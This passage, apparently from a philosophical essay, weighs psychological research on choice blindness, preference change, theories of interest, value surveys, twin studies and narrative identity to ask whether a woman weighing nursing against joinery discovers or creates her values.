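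Hall and his colleagues extended the method to moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with statements on a form attached to a clipboard. One statement was that the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. When a participant turned the page, a patch of paper came off, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left her marks in place. The experimenter then asked her to read out and explain some of her answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

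During a Swedish election campaign, the same group altered people's answers about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite political camp.

These people might only have been going along with the experimenter. To test this, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked participants to rate the same political issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers, and after a week their views were still closer to the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 found the same pattern. People who were more involved in politics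 were no better at correcting the changes.

So a person can sincerely endorse an attitude because she is mistaken about what she said before, and her endorsement can then help to make the attitude real. This is a problem for the view that endorsement is only evidence of a value that already existed. Producing reasons seems to contribute to this effect, which fits Wilson's finding that writing down reasons changed what people chose.

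These experiments don't show that people have no political or moral attitudes of their own. Someone may forget where she marked a scale and still have firm views about surveillance, and she had good reason to trust a form in her own handwriting. Many participants noticed the changes. Reversing one answer is also very different from reversing a commitment that runs through someone's life. If the college mistakenly thanked Nadia for accepting a place on its plumbing course, she would not start giving reasons for having chosen it.

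### When the question reverses the answer

In choice blindness experiments, people are wrong about what they answered. But their answers can also conflict when nobody has deceived them. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets like these:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise losing $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise losing $1.50

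The safer bet is worth $3.86 on average and the riskier one $3.85. When people had to say which bet they would rather play, they often picked the safer one, but when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they usually asked more for the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

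The usual explanation is that people asked for a price start from the $16 prize and adjust down too little, while people asked which bet to play focus more on the chance of winning. Slovic and others concluded that many preferences are constructed, meaning that people form them when asked instead of retrieving them from memory. On that view, a student has no ranking of the two bets until someone asks her about them.

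Preference reversals are the clearest experimental case for the method test, but someone who thinks we detect our values could reply that pricing is a bad way to find out which bet a person prefers, and that her choice could still reveal a real preference. Most people don't know how to put a price on a bet, and later research traced many reversals to people pricing the riskier bet too high. The reply is plausible for some people and some bets, but it is less convincing because choices also depend on how the options are worded.

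Eldar Shafir's best-known example is closer to a question of values. In 1993, he described two divorced parents to two groups of people. One parent was average in every respect. The other had both striking advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and striking disadvantages, such as a lot of travel for work. When he asked the first group who should get custody, 64% named the second parent. When he asked the other group who should be denied custody, 55% named the same parent. If wording made no difference, these figures should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. Shafir argued that people look for advantages when they are choosing and for disadvantages when they are rejecting. But in 2021, other researchers repeated eight of his problems with 1,026 people and found no consistent effect, so the custody example is weak evidence.

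The evidence from bets is much firmer, and economists who set out to discredit it confirmed it instead. It shows that how a question is asked can determine the answer when the options are nearly equal and the question is unfamiliar. People don't reverse their answers this way when asked whether they would rather win or lose $16.

### From posters to personal values

Participants in these experiments mostly expressed preferences, and a preference for one print over another need not express a personal value. Lee and Holyoak cite studies in which similar processes shifted people's evaluations while they were making weightier medical, legal, educational and career decisions. But those studies concern how people evaluate particular options, not what they treat as important in judging their lives.

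Two features of Nadia's choice should make a change more likely. She found it hard to decide, and the spread is largest after hard choices. Nursing and joinery are also very different, and according to *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, the spread is especially large when the options differ greatly in their attributes. Brehm saw an early hint of this when 30 of his students happened to choose between similar articles, such as a toaster and a sandwich grill. In three of the four small groups of these students, the ratings moved closer together instead of apart.

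Other features of Nadia's case suggest the opposite. She has years of experience in nursing and two in furniture repair, so she is probably less uncertain about each than someone rating an unfamiliar print. If Lee and Daunizeau are right, she has less to revise. Unlike people rating snacks, she also has others to remind her of what she used to think.

The effect was also small. After subtracting the part that the artifact explains, choosing moved two prints apart by at most about one place out of 15 in Chen and Risen's studies. A shift of that size could decide which of two nearly equal things comes first, and choice seemed able to do that even if Taylor is right about radical choice. It could hardly make someone care deeply about something she had been indifferent to, and none of these experiments produced such a change.

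Personal values also last, but the evidence on how long these changes last is limited. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* reports that people's preferences between holiday destinations were still changed two and a half to three years after a hypothetical choice. Izuma and Murayama doubt the comparison behind this result, because the control choices were made three years after the others and may have been more or less noisy. They add that the researchers reported no significant difference between the two conditions at the later date. Lee and Holyoak found that much of the change faded within one session, and Strandberg's follow-up ended after a week.

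Answers about surveillance or taxation are closer to values than preferences for snacks are, because people give reasons for them and use them to judge right and wrong. But a value such as independence normally appears in many opinions, feelings and decisions over several years. Altering one answer shows how easily that answer changes, and a person could change it without changing anything else she cares about.

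The experiments may also underestimate the effect of a real commitment. Psychologists isolate the act of choosing by removing almost everything that normally follows it. If Nadia takes the course, she will spend a year getting better at joinery, make friends who care about it, and hear less and less from people on the ward. Beauvoir thought that projects come to matter through this kind of repetition, and an experiment in which someone picks a poster and re-ranks it ten minutes later can't test her claim.

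Given these findings, Nadia's satisfaction will not prove that she valued craft all along if she is pleased with her decision a year from now. She would probably also have come to think somewhat better of nursing if she had stayed, and her satisfaction would then have seemed to prove that she had valued nursing all along.

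## Beliefs that passions are found or developed, and their effects

Suppose Nadia takes the furniture course and spends most of her second month sharpening chisels, which bores her. If she thinks she discovered a passion for craft before she applied, she may take her boredom as a sign that she was wrong. If she thinks passions grow with practice, she may take it as an ordinary part of learning. Her belief about where interests come from could therefore affect whether she still cares about craft at the end of the year.

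### Fixed and growth theories of interest

O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton (2018), in *Implicit Theories of Interest*, call such beliefs implicit theories, common-sense assumptions that people may never have stated. People with a fixed theory believe that interests hardly change and only have to be found, while those with a growth theory believe that people develop them. Dweck, a psychologist, had earlier studied similar beliefs about intelligence, and she and her colleagues adapted her questionnaire to ask about interests. People rated how far they agreed, for instance, that their core interests won't really change, whatever they are exposed to.

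The researchers carried out five studies with 470 participants. The first three concerned subjects outside people's existing interests. Stanford University's *Instead of ‘finding your passion,’ try developing it* describes how they recruited students who called themselves "techies" (drawn to science and technology) or "fuzzies" (drawn to the arts and humanities). Each student read one article about technology and one about the humanities. Those who believed that interests are fixed were less open to the article from outside their own area. This belief probably makes some difference itself, rather than just being more common among people with narrow interests, because the researchers found the same pattern when they induced the beliefs experimentally.

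In the fourth study, people who held a fixed theory were more likely to expect boundless motivation once they had found a passion, and they did not anticipate difficulties.

In the fifth study, the researchers induced one theory or the other, then showed people a video about black holes and the origin of the universe, which fascinated most of them. Participants then read a difficult scientific article on the same topic. Their interest fell within minutes, and it fell significantly more among those induced to hold the fixed theory. O'Keefe and his colleagues suggest that "difficulty may have signaled that it was not their interest after all".

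A made-up calculation shows how this could happen to someone who reasons well. Suppose that Nadia starts the course 70% confident that craft is a real passion of hers. She thinks she would have an 80% chance of being bored by the chisels if it were not. If she also thinks that a real passion would leave her only a 20% chance of being bored, then after a boring month her confidence should be:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%

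If she instead expects even a real passion to be boring at this stage, with a chance of 70%, her confidence should barely move:

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 67%

The two results differ only because she expects a passion to be easier in one case than in the other. The calculation doesn't depend on whether her passion existed before she looked for it. She could believe that she has always loved craft but that learning it will be tedious, and then she would have no special reason to give up. So the harm in the fifth study may come from the expectation of ease found in the fourth study, rather than from the belief that interests are there to be discovered.

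The studies are also small, averaging 94 people each. Being less interested in an article about black holes does not show that a person would give up astronomy.

### What the questionnaire measures

The fixed theory combines the claim that interests exist before people find them with the claim that interests don't change. One can be true without the other. A person might discover an interest that had grown unnoticed for two years, then lose it five years later. Beauvoir thought people build up their projects by acting on them, but that the results are very hard to change.

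*Can You Develop New Interests?* (2021), a study from the University of Southern California, finds a related problem in the word "change". A change in intelligence can only mean becoming more or less intelligent, but a person's interests can change because one fades or because she acquires another. Someone who takes up a new hobby every year but is sure she will always love music could honestly agree that her core interests won't change. Her answer would count as support for a fixed theory, although she is very open to new interests.

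In the same study, 82 Singaporean students on graduate courses answered reworded questions. If fixed and growth theories are opposite ends of one scale, people who agree with the fixed statements should reject the growth statements about as firmly, and the correlation between the two sets of answers should be close to −1. It was −0.42. The standard correction for unreliable questions, which weaken a correlation, brings it only to about −0.56. Some of the remaining gap may come from people who tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. Still, treating the theories as two related beliefs fitted the answers better than treating them as one, and the same was true for the original questions.

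A person may thus hold both beliefs at once, for example by thinking that interests resist change but can change with effort. This makes the fifth study harder to interpret, because comparing people induced to hold a fixed theory with people induced to hold a growth theory can't show whether the fixed theory discouraged people or the growth theory encouraged them.

### Finding the right work or growing into it

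Chen, Ellsworth and Schwarz (2015), in *Finding a Fit or Developing It*, looked at similar beliefs about jobs. Fit theorists think people achieve a passion for work by finding the right line of work, while develop theorists think people cultivate it over time. Across four studies, the two beliefs led to different patterns of motivation, but both could help people do well and be happy in their work.

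This result is more encouraging for people who hope to find a passion than the results about black holes. One possible reason is that employees can often change jobs. A fit theorist who leaves a dull job after three months may soon find one she loves, while a develop theorist might spend ten years trying to become interested in accountancy. Believing in fit should do more harm when there are few alternatives or when all of them are dull at first, as most skilled trades probably are.

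The success of fit theorists doesn't show that they were right about where their passion came from. Someone convinced that she has found the right job will look for what suits her in it, and may come to love it as a result. If choosing a thing makes people like it a little more, as the better experiments suggest, many people's jobs will seem to have suited them from the start.

A later paper, *Fanning the Flames of Passion*, reports that people with a develop mindset were more likely to say they would use strategies for cultivating a passion. These were intentions, and people who intend to practise often don't. The paper also mentions research on love, which treats the belief that couples can overcome their problems as independent of the belief that partners are either destined for each other or not. A man can think that he has met the right woman and that they will have to work at their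 marriage, just as Nadia can think that craft is right for her and that she will have to work at it.

How much these beliefs matter may depend on where people live. O'Keefe, Horberg and colleagues (2021), in *Should you pursue your passion as a career?*, discuss cultural differences in how much people emphasise passion when choosing careers. Where people choose a job mainly to support their parents, boredom might not make them doubt their choice, whether they believe passions are found or developed.

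### Trials in schools and universities

If a fixed theory discourages new interests, teaching people a growth theory should help them develop some. O'Keefe, Dweck, Walton and E. J. Horberg tested this with arts students who had to take math and science courses. Yale-NUS College's *A growth-mindset intervention boosts interest in math and science* (2023) reports that new students spent 30 minutes online during orientation, reading and writing about how interests develop and why new ones might be useful. By the end of the year, those who had not thought of themselves as a "math and science person" were more interested in their math and science courses, and got better grades in them, than similar students in a control group. Progress Focused's *Growth mindset intervention increases interest in math and science* (2023) reports that the pilot study had 175 students and the main study had 580.

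A second trial went in the other direction, at a school in Singapore known for mathematics and science that had begun to give the arts and humanities equal weight. Jönköping University's *MMTC Researcher Co-Authors Study on Mindset Intervention to Support Multidisciplinary Education* (2025) reports that 151 students took part, assigned to groups at random. According to University of Exeter's *Science students develop interest in arts following brief intervention*, one group spent half an hour on reading and writing that introduced them to research on how interests develop and to stories from older students who had acquired new ones. These students also wrote short essays, for example about a time they had unexpectedly become interested in something. The other group learned study skills.

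Seven months later, the first group identified more strongly with the arts and no less strongly with science. They also felt a stronger sense of belonging at the school than the other students did. In the study-skills group, students who came to identify with the arts tended to feel that they belonged less, but the module removed this pattern in the first group.

The claim about grades in Singapore is weaker. The researchers report an indirect effect, which they calculate roughly like this:

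indirect effect = (effect of the module on belonging) × (link between belonging and grades)

Because the researchers assigned the module at random, they can be fairly confident that it caused the difference in belonging. They can be less sure that belonging improves grades, because they did not assign belonging at random and students may feel that they belong because their grades are good. The same doubt applies to the claim that the arts students in the earlier trial got better grades because they had become more interested.

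It is also unclear how much of either result is due to the belief. The Singapore module included a theory of interest, but it also told science students that older students at their school had come to enjoy the arts. The second message might have mattered more to a student who was privately curious about poetry. Some students might also have reported an interest in the arts because they knew the school wanted them to have one, though this is less likely seven months later.

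O'Keefe worked on the 2018 paper and both trials, so the findings still need independent replication. Research on beliefs about ability has a longer record and suggests some caution. UT Austin's *a growth mindset intervention can change students grades* (2019) covers a trial with more than 12,000 American ninth graders in 65 schools. Teaching them that ability can grow raised lower achievers' grades by about 0.10 of a grade point, especially where the school's culture supported the message. Higher achievers' grades did not improve, but these students were more likely to take harder classes. Brez and colleagues (2020), in *Failure to Replicate*, gave university students either a growth mindset message or one about study skills, and found no meaningful difference in their academic success. A review discussed by IES (2022), the research arm of the US Department of Education, found potentially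 positive effects on college students' achievement and no discernible effect on full-time enrolment. None of this research concerned interests, but if half an hour of reading changes beliefs about interests in a similar way, its effects are probably small and depend on what happens in the classroom afterwards.

### How the belief can seem to confirm itself

It may be useful to believe that interests grow even if it is false, just as it may help a nervous speaker to believe that her audience likes her. So the benefits of a growth theory don't show that it is true. However, the way a fixed theory does harm affects how much we should trust the everyday evidence for it:

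belief that a real passion is easy → boredom seems a bad sign → less practice → little interest develops → "it was never my passion"

If Nadia gave up after the month of chisels, she would remember craft as something she had been wrong about and never find out whether she would have loved it by the spring. After three or four such attempts, she could reasonably feel that her experience supports the fixed theory, but she would have had the same experience if her interests took a year to grow and she always stopped after a month.

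People can also keep believing a growth theory when their experience seems to contradict it. A man who has disliked accountancy for ten years can always tell himself that he hasn't tried hard enough.

One could argue that the trials directly refute the fixed theory, since a student's interests aren't fixed if half an hour of reading can lead her to acquire an interest in the arts. A defender of the detection view could fairly reply that the module may only have persuaded students to give the arts a proper chance, and that those who did so discovered a liking they already had but hadn't noticed. In that case the belief affected what they discovered but didn't create the liking. Kirwin could say something similar about worth. She is a realist, but she would still expect interests to develop, because on her view practice trains people to see what is good in a subject.

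An experiment could help test whether interests are found or developed by randomly assigning students to a year of pottery or astronomy. If most came to love their assigned subject, and nothing about them beforehand predicted who would, it would be hard to believe that each had already had that interest. If only some did, and their earlier tastes predicted which ones, the detection view would be more plausible. Existing trials don't answer this question because they varied whether students learned that interests can develop, not which subjects they studied.

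An interest may last for years partly because the person believes that people can change, so its lasting doesn't necessarily mean it was fixed. *Consistency of interest* (Chan et al., 2025) followed 275 Hong Kong adolescents from late 2017 to early 2020, a period of social upheaval. Those who believed more strongly that people can change their personal attributes were more persistent in keeping up interests that fitted their purposes, and this persistence predicted that they would find life more meaningful. The study measured a general belief about change and did not assign it at random, so it doesn't establish that the belief caused the persistence.

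### From interests to values

An interest is a tendency to want to engage with something again, and it need not be a personal value. Someone can read about black holes every evening without judging her life by how much she knows about them. Many values, such as loyalty to one's family, are not topics that a person might find interesting or dull. People often find it tedious to visit a relative in hospital, but hardly anyone concludes from this that they don't value their family.

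The Singapore trial comes closest to measuring values, because it measured whether students identified with the arts as well as whether they enjoyed them. But a student could come to think of herself as an arts person without treating art as a standard for how to live. Tiberius and Frankfurt would also ask, for example, whether she endorses the interest on reflection or would mind losing it.

People also talk about discovering or creating themselves as a whole. The psychologists Rebecca Schlegel, Matthew Vess and Jamie Arndt studied these two metaphors for the "true self" in a 2012 paper, *To Discover or to Create*. The metaphor Nadia uses could affect her much as a theory of interest does. If she thinks she must discover who she is, her doubts about leaving the ward may alarm her more than if she thinks she is still making herself. But a metaphor could comfort or frighten her without being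 accurate. She could also use different metaphors for different parts of her life, and might think that she discovered her need for quiet and built her love of craft.

The step from interests to values is most plausible where a value depends on practice. Craft is an example, because Nadia can't learn what it is like to make a good drawer until she has made several bad ones. If she expects a true value to feel certain from the beginning, she may abandon craft before it can become important to her. Independence seems different, since she could care about it deeply without any training. People's beliefs about their values can't show whether values of either kind usually last, so answering that would take surveys that follow people over many years.

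## Surveys that follow people's values over time

Suppose Nadia had filled in a questionnaire about her values at 25, long before she repaired her first chair, and again every few years. Her answers would show what she cared about at each age without relying on her memory. Psychologists have followed thousands of people this way, and most now interpret the answers using Shalom Schwartz's theory of values.

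### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, identifies ten values that he thinks people in all cultures recognise. Nine of them fall into four groups:

- openness to change: self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (excitement)
- self-enhancement: achievement (success by social standards) and power (status and control over others)
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition
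- self-transcendence: benevolence (care for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature)

The tenth, hedonism, lies between the first two groups. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. If a manager tells Nadia to do something she objects to, she can obey, which serves conformity and security, or refuse, which serves self-direction. Someone who valued both sides highly would face this conflict repeatedly, so most people favour one side.

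In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people rate items such as "authority" from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In another, they read short descriptions, for instance of someone who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and report how much that person is like them. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each person's average:

score for a value = average rating of its items − average rating of all items

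If Nadia rates self-direction 5.5 and her average rating across all values is 4.5, she scores +1 for self-direction. A colleague who rates it 6 and averages 6 scores 0. The scores therefore measure priorities, so Nadia's score for self-direction could fall just because she came to care more about other things.

Schwartz later divided the ten values into 19. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested a questionnaire for these 19 values on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of them reliably in the vast majority of groups.

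### How far people keep their priorities

Values can be stable in one sense and change in another. If everyone came to rate security half a point higher, the average would rise, but everyone would keep the same place relative to the others. Psychologists call this rank-order stability and measure it by correlating people's earlier scores with their later ones. A correlation of 1 means people keep their relative positions, and 0 means the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones. If half the group moved up and half moved down, the average might stay the same while the correlation fell.

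In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys from 2008 to 2020. The correlation between people's values in one survey and the next, one to three years later, averaged 0.53. Between the first survey and the last, it averaged 0.44.

A correlation of 0.53 might suggest that people's values change a lot within a few years. But if it reflected only lasting changes, and each change were independent of the one before, the changes would add up over the six intervals. The correlation over 12 years would then be about 0.53⁶, or 0.02, which is far below 0.44. Much of the apparent change must therefore come from things that don't accumulate, such as hasty answers, ambiguous words and passing moods. A rough correction treats the observed correlation as a product:

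observed correlation = reliability of the answers × stability of the values

If values drift at a steady rate, projecting the decline from 0.53 to 0.44 back to an interval of zero gives a reliability of about 0.55. The stability of the values themselves over 12 years would then be 0.44 / 0.55, or about 0.8. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that most people's broad priorities change slowly, though some may change considerably.

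The values of the youngest generation, the Millennials, changed most. The correlation between their self-direction scores 12 years apart was only 0.27, compared with 0.57 among Baby Boomers. As a group, the Millennials also came to value stimulation less and security, universalism and self-direction more.

Leijen and colleagues included only people who answered every survey, who may be unusually settled or public-spirited. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) therefore also included people who had answered only some of the surveys, analysing 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same panel. They too found that individuals' values changed, and more so at younger ages. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* similarly concludes, from two German panels covering more than 25 years, that values keep developing in adulthood but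 more slowly than earlier in life.

Any of these surveys could miss what happened to Nadia. Smallenbroek and Stanciu measured self-direction by how people rated being creative and having wisdom. Nadia might have given both the same high rating before and after she first held a chisel, because she was already creative in her cooking. Her score would then stay the same, although craft had become one of the most important things in her life. Even if her rating changed, it might only be because she now understood "creative" differently.

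### Growing up, becoming a parent and living through a crisis

*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 811 pupils, aged 15 on average, at the beginning and end of a school year. The correlations between the two surveys ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. On average, the pupils came to care more about power, achievement and self-direction, and less about benevolence and universalism.

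Individual pupils' values also changed in a pattern that resembled Schwartz's circle. When one value became more important to a pupil, the values next to it tended to rise slightly and those opposite it tended to fall. The scoring method makes some values fall when others rise, but it doesn't determine which ones. Careless answers alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but passing moods could. A pupil who had just quarrelled with a teacher might rate freedom higher and obedience lower for a day, and two surveys can't show whether such a change lasted.

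In a further study by Bardi and colleagues, 135 Australian adults completed a values survey twice, two years apart, and reported major events in between, such as bereavement or a change of school. Values changed more in people who had been through more upheaval, but the correlation was only 0.25. Upheaval therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in how much values changed, and age accounted for less.

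Becoming a parent may change people's values. Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime* describes a 2018 study in which Lönnqvist and colleagues followed Finnish couples from pregnancy until three months after the birth. The new mothers moved towards conservation values, such as security and conformity. Three months is too short to show that the change lasts, especially when the parents are sleeping little and have a newborn to protect.

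If the change is real, it is a problem for both sides of the debate. A mother who cares much more about security than she did a year ago has not simply discovered a priority she already had. But she didn't decide to have it either, and may not have noticed the change. Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin's model of value change allows for this. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that, in this model, an event in someone's surroundings can change her values through an "automatic" or an "effortful" route. A change through the automatic route is evidence against the claim that her values were fixed beforehand, but it is not evidence that she created them.

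Some changes in values also reverse. Researchers who compared groups of people before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that security became more important and later returned to its earlier level. If the last survey had come soon after the attacks, they could have mistaken that reaction for a lasting change.

### Selection and socialisation

A survey might find that furniture-makers care more about independence than nurses do. People who already valued independence may have been drawn to the trade, or furniture-makers may have come to value it by working alone. Psychologists call the first selection and the second socialisation. The difference should already exist when people enter the trade if selection is responsible, and grow afterwards if socialisation is. Following people over time to check this is the closest that surveys have come to applying the timing test to ordinary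 life.

In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues studied police trainees, university students and migrants. They asked whether each group's values already suited the new setting near the start of the transition, and whether those values came to suit it better.

The 39 police trainees answered the survey in their second week and again nine months later. By the first survey, they had only taken lessons, sworn an oath and received their uniforms. Yet they already gave more importance to conformity and power, and less to self-direction, than 912 people of similar age in a national survey. Over the next nine months they worked alongside experienced officers and had to make arrests, but their values did not move any further towards those expected of the police. If anything, conformity became slightly less important to them.

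This seems to favour selection, but police forces also choose whom to accept, so the trainees may not have done all the selecting. The trainees also answered in class, and a new recruit may exaggerate her respect for authority without meaning to deceive. A study of 39 people could also easily miss a small change.

The second study gives better evidence about timing. Bardi and colleagues followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students in England from the start of their first year to the start of their third. From the beginning, the psychology students cared more about benevolence and universalism and much less about power, and neither group then moved towards the values of its future profession. Bardi and colleagues also surveyed 107 prospective students who were fairly or completely sure of their subject, 8 to 11 months before their courses would begin. The gap between the two subjects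 in the importance of power was already 1.29 points, compared with 1.19 among the first-year students.

University teaching can't have produced a gap that existed before anyone enrolled. Choosing a subject might have, since the prospective students had mostly made up their minds and people tend to like something more after choosing it. But the gap among the first-year students was roughly 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of choosing in the better laboratory studies. Choosing psychology would have had to change people's values much more than choosing between snacks changes their tastes, so it is more likely that most of the gap existed before they chose.

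Values showed some signs of changing later. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to care more about power. Bardi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the new plan changed the students' values or the other way round.

Migration changes more of a person's life than a new course or job does. The third study followed 151 Poles who had arrived in Britain within the previous three months, and surveyed them again nine and eighteen months later. On arrival they already differed from people in Poland on six of the eight values for which Bardi and colleagues had predicted a difference, mostly in the direction of British values. For example, they cared more about self-direction and less about tradition. Over the next year and a half, their overall priorities became more like those of British people.

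The results for power, which mattered in all three studies, illustrate the general pattern. The scales differ, so figures in different rows can't be compared directly.

| | Importance of power at the first survey | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Police trainees | 0.56 above the British public | none after nine months |
| Psychology students | 1.19 below business students | +0.15 after two years (not significant) |
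| Polish migrants | 0.73 below people in Poland | +0.34 after eighteen months |

Bardi and colleagues conclude that a new setting changes people's values mainly when it changes many parts of their lives at once. Someone whose job leaves no room for independence can still pursue it at weekends, as Nadia did with her chairs, but a migrant has fewer parts of her old life left in which to pursue her old values.

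The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The migrants' score for power rose towards the British average, but the Polish average was higher still, so they may have been returning to their earlier priorities after an unusual few months. Their score for self-direction was close to the British average when they arrived and then rose above it, which doesn't look like adapting to British values. Bardi and colleagues suggest that the migrants may have overcompensated, or may have found more opportunities to live independently.

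Overall, the three studies support selection more strongly than socialisation. People's broad values often suit a new life before it has had much time to change them. A detection view would lead us to expect this, but the studies show only that the values came before the transition. The psychology students may have formed theirs earlier, for example by looking after a younger brother at 15, perhaps in the gradual way that Beauvoir described. If Nadia answered a questionnaire on her first day at the college, her love of craft would seem to have been there all along, even though she might not have had it three years earlier.

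### What twin studies add

If values come before the settings people choose, one might suspect that they are inborn. Researchers study this by comparing identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* describes the usual method, which divides the differences between people into three parts: those due to genes, those due to surroundings that twins share, and everything else, including measurement error. In its simplest form, the calculation for genes is:

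heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If, hypothetically, scores for conformity correlated at 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.40, meaning that genetic differences accounted for 40% of the variation in conformity scores in that population. Shared surroundings would account for 5%. The remaining 55% would include variation caused by careless answers, so an unreliable questionnaire makes values look less heritable than they are.

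The simple formula can also underestimate heritability if conservatives tend to marry each other, because their fraternal twins will then share more than half of the relevant genes. *Missing compared to what?* describes a study of social attitudes that, to help account for this, added data on spouses to data on twins.

Genes seem to have some influence on values. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) note in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* that twin studies have shown that values and personality share genetic influences. They also scored each person on genetic variants linked to neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. The score's link with people's values varied in a wave around Schwartz's circle of values, positive on one side and negative on the other.

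An inherited influence can take decades to have an effect. Going grey at 45 is partly heritable, even though the person's hair wasn't grey at 15. Similarly, a child who inherits an anxious temperament might avoid risks, choose a safe job and spend twenty years among cautious colleagues before security becomes one of her central values. If her identical twin followed a similar path, researchers would count the resemblance as genetic, although both women formed the value as adults. Heritability also describes differences within a population, so a figure of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of Nadia's love of craft came from her genes.

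Research on two political attitudes related to values suggests that values keep developing after childhood. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* found that both attitudes (roughly, deference to authority and a preference for social hierarchy, respectively) are partly genetic. People differed more from each other in these attitudes as adults than as adolescents. Especially for authoritarianism, this increase came from environments that twins shared rather than from a growing influence of their genes.

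Low heritability would not show that people create their values either. Nadia might have absorbed her respect for good work at six from a grandfather who mended clocks. Geneticists could count his influence as environmental, but at 34 she would still be discovering a value she had never chosen.

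## Life stories and the values formed in telling them

If someone asked Nadia why craft matters to her, she would probably tell a story. She might begin with watching her grandfather mend clocks when she was six. At fifteen she looked after her younger brother while their mother worked evenings. She became a nurse, dropped out of two evening classes, started repairing her neighbours' chairs, and last winter turned down the post at the clinic.

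She could tell this as a story about finishing things. Her grandfather taught her the pleasure of seeing a job through, which she rarely gets on the ward and would not have got at the clinic either. The evening classes never got as far as making anything. The chairs finally gave her that pleasure, and the furniture course is the natural next chapter.

She could also tell it as a story about caring for what others have given up on. Her grandfather mended clocks for people who couldn't afford new ones. She looked after her brother and then her patients, left the classes because she kept covering colleagues' shifts, and refused the clinic because the ward was short-staffed. Even her hobby is taking in unwanted chairs. In this story, the natural next step is to stay on the ward.

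Both stories could be true, since Nadia may have left the classes partly because they bored her and partly because the ward needed her. But they support different values. Can she discover which story is really hers, or does she settle the matter by telling one of them?

### Stories that explain a life and stories that make a person

Alasdair MacIntyre thinks that we can understand an action or commitment only as part of a story. Someone who saw Nadia sanding a chair leg couldn't tell from that alone whether she was earning money, avoiding her family or practising for the course. In a passage that Galen Strawson quotes in *Against Narrativity* (2004), MacIntyre says that to ask what is good for me is to ask how best to live out the unity of my life and complete it. He compares this unity to that of a quest for the good. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur similarly asks how people could give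 their lives as a whole an ethical character without gathering them into a narrative.

The claim about understanding is plausible on a small scale. To understand why Nadia refused the clinic, we need to know what was happening that winter, but we may not need to know about her grandfather. The claim that we need the story of her whole life requires a further argument.

Marya Schechtman makes a stronger claim, that a person creates her identity only by forming an autobiographical narrative. Schechtman requires the story to be essentially accurate. Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, describes a professor in Oregon whose self-narrative is about a prince in medieval Spain. That story is too far from the professor's life to create a self. But the accuracy requirement doesn't help Nadia choose between two accurate stories. Schechtman also says that if people can't articulate an element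 of their story, it is only partially theirs. This seems wrong about the joiner who redoes hidden joints and never talks about craft, because his devotion to good work is surely as much his own as a more talkative joiner's is.

### Velleman's self-fulfilling narrator

A story could be both invented and accurate if telling it led the teller to act it out. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, develops this idea in response to Daniel Dennett, who thinks that the self is a fictional character in an autobiography composed by the brain. Dennett imagines a robot that tells the story of a character called Gilbert as it moves around. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes Gilbert being hit. Velleman points out that a robot able to report where it has been could also announce where it is going, and then go there. It might work like this:

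1. Two of the robot's programs compete to control its movements. One would send it to a cupboard for new batteries, and the other would send it to the library for a book.
2. A narrating program keeps the story up to date, including the fact that these two programs are competing.
3. The narrating program looks for the continuation that makes most sense given the story so far.
4. The robot announces, "I'm on my way to the library."
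5. The robot also has a tendency to keep its movements consistent with its story. This adds to the pull of the library, so the robot goes there and the announcement comes true.

Some made-up numbers show when this works. Suppose the pull of the cupboard is 6, the pull of the library is 5, and the tendency to act out the story adds 2 to whichever destination the robot announces:

announces the library: 5 + 2 = 7, against 6 for the cupboard

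announces the cupboard: 6 + 2 = 8, against 5 for the library

Either announcement would come true, so the robot isn't reporting a destination that was already settled. But if its batteries were nearly flat and the pull of the cupboard rose to 9, announcing the library would bring the library's pull to only 7, and the announcement would be false.

Velleman thinks people often do the same. Someone pottering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home", and saying it prompts her to leave. She isn't pretending, because she understands that her words are part of the reason she goes. Her words would have no effect if she had too little wish to leave, and they would merely report the fact if she were certain to leave anyway. Similarly, a man can become interested in jazz partly by thinking of himself as interested in it, but he can't become Napoleon by thinking that he is Napoleon.

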